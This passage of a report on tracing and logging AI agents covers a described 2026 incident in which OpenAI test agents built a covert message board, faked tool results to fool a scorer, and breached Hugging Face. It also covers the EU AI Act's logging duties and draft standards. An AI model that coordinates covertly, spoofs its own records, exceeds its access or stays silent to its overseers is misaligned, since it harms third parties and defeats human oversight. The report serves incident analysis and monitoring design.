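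Nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by matching items that appeared in both companies' records. The alert on 19 July had no apparent connection with Hugging Face. But the next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. Its own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

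### The records and their gaps

| Record | Who held it | How investigators read it | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face | The company reconstructed over 17,000 events | The model behind the attack |
| Contents of the message board, copied on 20 July | OpenAI | METR used software to sort 1.2 million entries into messages and files | Messages that agents sent by other routes |
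| About 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning | OpenAI | AI agents read them, and people checked selected passages | Missing stretches, no times for single actions, some false tool results |
| Transcripts from before 6 July | OpenAI | METR saw one | Nearly all of the first board's history |

The figure for Hugging Face's events comes from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Dubach summarises the company's own timeline and dates the first recovered action to 9 July, two days before the agents entered its production systems.

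Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so METR had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 worth of model time, or roughly $300 per transcript, including repeated passes and the analysis of the board.

The AI readers were unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository without making clear that the agent had disguised it. METR had another AI reader review the episode, and that reader suggested the first account might have overstated the problem because other agents on the board had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but is not confident that it would have caught them.

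To estimate how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant board activity. Because parts of many transcripts were lost, the collection shows only a little over 90 percent of that activity.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, also contain tool results that agents faked. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so they worked out how to make one command appear in the record while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious trials like this, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find.

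However, OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI means that nobody altered a log after the software wrote it. The log would then accurately record a false reply, like the confirmations MedAgentBench gave for orders it never filed.

METR does not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It also did not establish how agents finally tried to cheat when they submitted their answers. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the board before OpenAI copied it, but could not rule it out because the agents had regained administrator rights by 19 July.

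### What one agent's record leaves out

In a log of tool calls, a message on the July board looked like a request to create a folder on the package server, with the message's text as the folder's name. The server returned a success code, just as the shop's payment system did for the wrong refund.

A transcript that included the agent's reasoning showed far more. Many agents wrote excitedly that they had found others, so reading one of these transcripts would have revealed that the board existed. But a single transcript would not have shown how many agents were cooperating or how they had divided the work.

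One agent, for example, sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents split up their assignments and passed parts on. Nine of 30 randomly sampled trajectories included work that originated with the first agent. A recipient's transcript might contain only an instruction from an unfamiliar name, without the chain of agents that passed it on.

Several agents also left behind scripts that would report to the board how the scoring program behaved after they submitted their answers, so the agents' own transcripts stop before the reports arrive. Recruiters on the board persuaded other agents, which had little of their budget left, to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks. A monitor that judged each run separately would count the resulting crashes as ordinary failures, even though the crashes gave the group useful information.

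Reconstructing the group's behaviour requires records that connect one run to another:

| What to record | What it establishes | The difficulty in this incident |
|---|---|---|
| A run identifier that the platform assigns | Which agent acted | Agents chose their own names, and one impersonated another by accident |
| The parent agent or other source of an instruction | Who set the work | Assignments passed through several agents |
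| Sender, receiver and message identifier | Who told whom | Any agent could read the board, so only records of reading show who received a message |
| The text of the message or a fingerprint of it | Whether both ends had the same message | Agents split a single file into hundreds or thousands of entries |
| Shared files and credentials, with each use | Which runs depended on the same item | One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials for the others to use |
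| The time of each action | What could have influenced what | METR had to estimate the times, and had only 20 exact ones to check its method against |

After the accidental impersonation, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys, and 429 messages carried signatures. These signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but an investigator still has to find out which run held it.

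### Recording both ends of a handoff

Operators often lack these links even for communication they planned. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system whose agents turn an engineer's request into a dashboard. Each agent that keeps a trace writes it to its own log, so following one request means joining several logs. The researchers note that passing the trace's identifier from agent to agent would let operators follow a request directly.

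*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from August 2026 that adds spans for messages between agents to the usual OpenTelemetry spans for model calls and tool calls. Each message has two spans, one for sending and one for receiving. Both can hold the sender, receiver, message identifier, channel, a short preview and a hash, which is a fingerprint that changes if the text changes. The tool can also put the trace's identifier into the message so that the receiving side can link the two spans.

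If the shop's refund agent had relied on a subagent that read the outdated note, an investigator could follow the link from the 480-dollar payment back to that subagent. Matching hashes would show that the message arrived unchanged, but not that it was correct.

The researchers tested the tool by adding delays to a two-agent demonstration, in which a planner hands a plan to a coder, and to ChatDev, an existing system whose agents design, write and test software together. Each system attempted 30 programming tasks five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay in the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay in the message from planner to coder. The researchers divided the extra running time by the length of the delay, so a result of 1 means a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

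| System | Delay in the model call: mean (median) | Delay in the message: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1.05 (1.04) | 1.30 (1.39) |
| ChatDev | 48.1 (13.9) | 59.2 (6.6) |

Seyedghorban and colleagues take the ChatDev figures as evidence that a small delay can cascade through many later steps. But a one-second pause does not normally change any text that the agents read, so it is hard to see why it would add nearly a minute. The models also generated new output in every run, and the paper does not report how much the fault-free runs varied in length, so a few unusually long runs could have raised the averages. The medians even reverse the order of the two delays in ChatDev. The test shows that the tool can insert a fault and record it at the right place in the trace, but not that message spans help anyone discover what went wrong. The tool does not yet compare traces or suggest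 causes itself.

### A channel that nobody planned

The tool would not have recorded the posts on the message board as messages, because it creates message spans only at points that a developer has marked. OpenAI's staff intended the package server for installing software, so they had no reason to mark it. The posts would have appeared as tool calls in separate traces, with nothing linking the agent that wrote a folder name to the agents that read it.

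Someone could still search the text of those tool calls if the operator had stored it. OpenAI found most of METR's transcripts by searching for the server location that the agents used as their board. But this kind of search works only once someone knows what to look for.

A better safeguard against unplanned channels is to record every read and write on any resource that several agents share, together with the platform's identifier for the run. These records would link two runs that used the same folder, even if nobody had recognised the folder's name as a message. The server's contents were also suspicious. Besides the 1.2 million entries that agents used for messages, the copied part of the server held 18.8 million others. METR estimated from a sample that fewer than 5 percent of those 18.8 million came from ordinary software installation.

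This would cover only the operator's own resources. Some agents also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. METR believes these routes carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

Agents can also influence later agents without sending them messages. According to OpenAI, the agents that set up the July board ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board was in use, and its training had rewarded improvised communication. OpenAI had replaced the server, but the model still had the tendency to improvise communication. To trace this influence, an investigator would need a record of which earlier runs had contributed to the model's training.

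### Having a record and observing it

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August. Opening a file is a single action, so a monitor could describe it without linking several agents or even several steps. A log entry made in June could have helped an investigator in August, but it could not have alerted anyone before then unless a person or a program had examined it.

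The Hugging Face attack took less time to trace, partly because the victim had noticed the intrusion and made it public. But people at OpenAI had observed parts of the problem long before. In late May, a team noticed an agent using the board, and on 27 June the responders identified both the board and the test the agents came from. OpenAI writes that when it rebuilt the server in early July, leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of this communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

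An operator therefore needs to measure how long an event takes to appear in the log separately from how long someone then takes to judge the entry and decide what to do. OpenAI has since set targets for the second period. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An operator cannot rely on the agents to raise the alarm instead. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them tried.

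### Would another unit have prevented the attack?

Much of the evidence points to failures of containment and review, which monitoring a different unit would not have fixed. Every agent could write to a server that the others could read, and the server gave them a route to the internet. If OpenAI had isolated each agent's use of the server, the agents could not have built the board there. Responders who knew about the first board allowed the test to continue.

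Even checking small units of activity might have been enough to raise an alarm. After the attack, OpenAI ran Codex's automatic reviewer, which checks single tool calls, on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both assessments after it knew what had happened, and METR did not verify them. An earlier page would have prevented the attack only if it had led to a different decision from the one made on 27 June.

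The containment explanation is convincing for the attack itself, but the choice of unit of analysis may have affected the repair in early July. OpenAI treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It removed the credential that the agents shared, blocked the vulnerable functions, rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July. The repair left the agents able to communicate, and by the next day they had a new board. A team that had examined the agents as a group would have asked how many were communicating and whether they would do so again, and it might have kept the tests on hold.

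The unit also determined what each company could say about its attacker. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's first disclosure, which attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent". Investigators could count about 700 participants only after matching the messages on the board to the runs that produced them.

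## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack could use only the records that OpenAI and Hugging Face happened to have. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically and companies to keep the resulting logs. Its logging articles cover AI systems in general and don't mention agents, tool calls or trajectories.

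### Duties and dates

A system usually counts as high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III does not list issuing refunds, so the shop in the refund example would probably have no logging duty under the Act.

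The European Commission's *Article 12* gives the text of the main duty. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events throughout its lifetime, including events relevant for these purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or which may result in a substantial modification
- helping the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer to monitor the system in operation

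The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan agent is both. The relevant risks are to health, safety or fundamental rights. A substantial modification is a later change that the original assessment did not cover and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

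*Article 19* of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties apply only to logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on personal data, may set a different period. Providers that are financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

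A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Under the original timetable, all of the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected.

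### What counts as an event

Article 12 requires events to be logged but does not define "event". An event has to be relevant to at least one of the purposes the article lists, but this doesn't specify how large an event is. A single tool call could be an event, and so could an agent's whole run or a change in how often the agent refuses applications.

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in a station with a police watchlist. For these systems, Article 12 lists four things that the log must contain at a minimum. The right-hand column is a comparison with agents that the Act itself does not make:

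| Required for remote biometric identification | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each use | Start and end of each run |
| The reference database that the system checked | The policy, note or document that the agent relied on |
| The input data that led to a match | The inputs behind a consequential action |
| The people who verified the result | The person who approved the action, if anyone did |

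A log with the equivalent fields would have helped explain the 480-dollar refund by recording that the rule came from the memory note. The refund agent's status codes give rough times but none of the other fields.

Article 12 does not specify what counts as one use. If a camera system runs all week and compares thousands of faces, that could be one use or thousands. A draft European standard, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines operational use as a continuous period in which the system is active and identifying people, so the whole week could be one use. The minimum also covers only inputs that led to a match. This limits how much data the log holds about passers-by, but an investigator could not use it to find out whom the system had failed to recognise.

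### A loan agent under the Act

Suppose a bank uses an agent to decide on small loans, and the Act's duties apply to it. The bank's policy requires a monthly income of 2,000 euros, but a note in the agent's memory gives an older threshold of 2,500 euros. Someone who earns 2,400 euros a month applies. The agent reads the application, the credit record and the note, then refuses the loan.

A minimal log would hold four calls, each with a time, an address and status 200. A linked trajectory would also hold the calls' contents, the model's outputs, the model version and an identifier that links them all to one run. The comparison below is analysis rather than settled law, because the duties do not yet apply and courts have not yet interpreted them.

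| Purpose in Article 12 | Log of calls and status codes | Linked trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Identify risks | Shows outages, but not that the refusal followed an outdated rule | Contains the note, the applicant's income and the refusal; a reviewer still needs the current policy |
| Identify substantial modifications | Shows if the agent starts using a new tool | Also shows a new model version or changed instructions |
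| Provider's monitoring after sale | Gives numbers of requests, speed and errors | Also lets the provider compare decisions, if it has lawful access to them |
| Deployer's monitoring in operation | Shows that the agent is running | Shows what the agent had read before each decision |

The trajectory serves every purpose better, but that does not prove that the Act requires it. Article 12 requires a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". A provider could argue that each call is an event, and that the call log is enough when combined with the loan decisions the bank stores elsewhere. But while the bank's record would show a refusal, neither record would show the threshold behind it. If neither can reveal that the agent is applying the wrong rule, the log does not seem to cover the events relevant for identifying that risk.

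A log could meet this objection without containing the whole trajectory. It would need a run identifier, the model version, the decision, and the text and date of whatever the agent used as its lending rule. But somebody would have to know beforehand that the lending rule needed to be recorded. If the error came from a misread payslip, the shorter log would not show it.

Some risks to fundamental rights do not appear in even a complete record of a single run. If the agent refused women more often than men with the same finances, each refusal might look reasonable, and only a comparison of many decisions would show the pattern. The bank could not make that comparison from status codes, but it could from linked runs if it also had data on the applicants' sex.

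### The draft standards

Two standards meant to supply the missing detail were still drafts in June 2026. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is the European draft that defines operational use. According to Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the first supplies the technical foundation and the second connects it to the Act. Smith reported on 5 June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final draft stage and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment. The German standards body DIN also lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

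CEN, the European standards body, plans to publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, six months before the first duties apply. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. If publication is delayed again, providers will have to interpret the term "events" themselves.

The European draft defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a set of circumstances. An event may be a single occurrence or a set of related ones, and events may form a causal chain. This definition is broad enough to cover a tool call, a run or a pattern across runs, so the draft allows logs to link events but doesn't require it. The draft's examples are mostly changes in sensor readings, performance, security status and data quality, which suit a factory system better than a loan agent.

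The definition also includes an expected change that does not occur. This is useful for agents because it would cover the hospital agents that sometimes filed no order and the loan agent that failed to open the current policy. Ordinary logging software writes an entry when something happens, so the provider has to specify what should have happened before the software can record that it didn't.

CEN's draft describes traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs a sufficient account of how the system was functioning. The account must let an authority or the provider check that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An account of how an agent was functioning is hardly sufficient if it leaves out the text that determined the agent's decision. A provider might still read the draft as support for a short log, because the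 loan agent was the approved version and was deciding on loans, as intended.

If the harm from a hazardous situation is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to arrange for logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For the loan agent, this might mean keeping logs well beyond six months, since an applicant may not learn for a year that the bank used the wrong threshold.

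ISO/IEC 24970 uses the single log entry as its basic unit. The draft, CEN's *Artificial intelligence - AI system logging* (2025), requires links between entries if the links are necessary to manage risk, relevant to the system's purpose and technically feasible. Providers choose which events to log according to risk and must justify their criteria in the technical documentation. The introduction acknowledges that developers "cannot fully know what is important to log" until the system is running, which is a good reason to record agents broadly at first and cut back later.

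VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists the information that the 2025 draft requires. Much of it concerns errors: codes, messages, severity, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. The loan agent's refusal would produce none of these. But under the draft, user requests and their outcomes also trigger log entries, and handoffs between AI systems are a source of log data, so a provider could use the draft as a basis for a linked record of an agent.

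In the United States, NIST has described the problem but not set a rule. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They write that tests before release are insufficient because AI outputs are typically non-deterministic, and that older methods for monitoring software and machine learning cover only a small part of what advanced systems need. The challenges they list include logging across distributed infrastructure, detecting deceptive behaviour and a lack of information sharing. What to monitor, and how often, are among their open questions. Their introduction mentions agents only in a footnote on "AgentOps", a term that firms have proposed for automated testing. The report supports the case for better logs but does not list what an agent's log should contain.

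### What fuller records cost

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that a bank could not practically keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call of the agents that handle its new clients. They give no figure for storage.

Storage is probably the smaller problem, judging by measured trace sizes. The median full trace in the fault-finding study by Zhang and colleagues was about 108,000 tokens, or roughly 430 kilobytes of text. If the loan agent handled 10,000 applications a day and every trace were that long, six months of records would take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. Backups and access controls would add to the cost, and agents that run for days can produce transcripts a hundred times as long, but a bank could still afford the storage.

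Processing costs more. At the six cents per trace that Zhang and colleagues paid, having a model read every application would cost about 600 dollars a day. The best model in that study raised a false alarm on 3 of 25 fault-free runs. If that rate held, the bank would get about 1,200 false alarms a day, enough to occupy nearly 40 full-time reviewers at 15 minutes each. A sample of 25 runs gives only a rough estimate, but even a tenth of that rate would keep four reviewers busy. Srikumar and Nguyen are therefore right to worry about review. They point to security teams, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day and 71 percent report burnout, and note that judging whether a decision was discriminatory also takes expert knowledge.

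They also give one measured example of a falling cost, though for checking rather than storage. Anthropic's classifiers, which check model outputs for policy violations, at first added 23 percent to the cost of running the model. Anthropic reduced this to about 1 percent by giving all traffic a light check and analysing only the suspicious part in depth. The saving may not carry over to the loan agent, because a light check is unlikely to flag a refusal that cites a plausible income threshold.

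Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for high-stakes agents and lighter monitoring for the rest, which fits the Act's division between high-risk and other systems. Their advice not to log every reasoning step and tool call is harder to follow for high-risk systems. Security teams save money by recording, for example, one network packet in a thousand, but a sample of loan decisions that small would rarely include the one an applicant complains about. It would be better to store every run and save money by having people read only some of them.

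Full records also contain a great deal of personal data, such as income, debts and family circumstances. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Visibility into AI Agents* that if agents act for people in many parts of life, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. They suggest tiered access, in which most staff would get only statistics, some would get records without names, and an investigator could request an identifiable record after showing a compelling need. Aggregated analysis like Anthropic's protects privacy well, but the bank can't use a group average to answer a complaint about one refusal, so it has to keep the identifiable record for at least the period the law requires.

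### Logs divided among companies

Even a bank that is willing to pay for full records may not be able to get them, because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, the data sit with several companies that do not share them. The Act's duties to keep logs extend only to logs under a company's control. For the loan refusal, the records might be divided as follows, though the last column is again an interpretation of the law:

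| Record | Probable holder | Does the Act require anyone to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, their results and the decision | The bank, or a company that runs the agent for it | Yes, if they are part of the system's automatic log |
| The model's full reasoning | The model's supplier | Unclear, especially if the supplier is not the provider of the loan agent |
| The credit record as it stood that morning | The credit bureau | Not under these articles, unless the agent's log includes a copy |

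Some suppliers may have no logs to share. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that cloud companies offered businesses services without logging, and that Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. A bank that chose such a service for privacy would have to store the prompts and outputs itself.

Two companies can also keep their logs for six months and still be unable to match them. After the July attack, OpenAI and Hugging Face relied on finding the same credentials in both sets of records. Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared format that would include the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. OpenTelemetry's conventions, though unfinished, already cover much of this. Companies would also need a run identifier that passes from one to the next, and a legal basis for requesting each other's matching records.

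### An early proposal for activity logs

The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues was an early proposal for logs designed around agents. It assesses three measures: identifiers that tell others when an agent is involved, monitoring in real time, and activity logs that record certain inputs and outputs. The researchers did not call for immediate adoption and wanted more work on feasibility and privacy first. Several of their ideas now have counterparts in law, draft standards or practice. These are parallels, and they do not show that the paper caused the later rules:

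| Proposal in 2024 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Record an agent's inputs, outputs and tool use | Common in tracing software, though often without the text; the Act requires only "events" |
| Record more detail where the risk is higher | Adopted in principle: the Act's duties cover high-risk systems, and the drafts tie logging requirements to risk |
| Keep logs long enough to trace delayed harm | Partly adopted: a six-month minimum, with longer retention for irreversible harm in the European draft |
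| Monitor agents in real time | In use at OpenAI, among others; separate from the duty to keep logs |
| Combine the logs of subagents and related agents | Possible under the drafts, but the Act's logging articles do not specifically require it |
| Have the providers of tools keep logs too | Absent from the Act's logging articles, unless the tool's provider is also the provider or deployer of the high-risk system |
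| Give outside parties an identifier for the agent | Absent from the Act's logging articles |

The absence of tool providers matters most when reconstructing what an agent did. Chan and colleagues argue that the deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affects the agent, while the tool provider's log may show more about the tool's own effects. In an extreme case from the hospital benchmark, an agent confirmed orders it had never sent, and only the record server could have shown that none had arrived.
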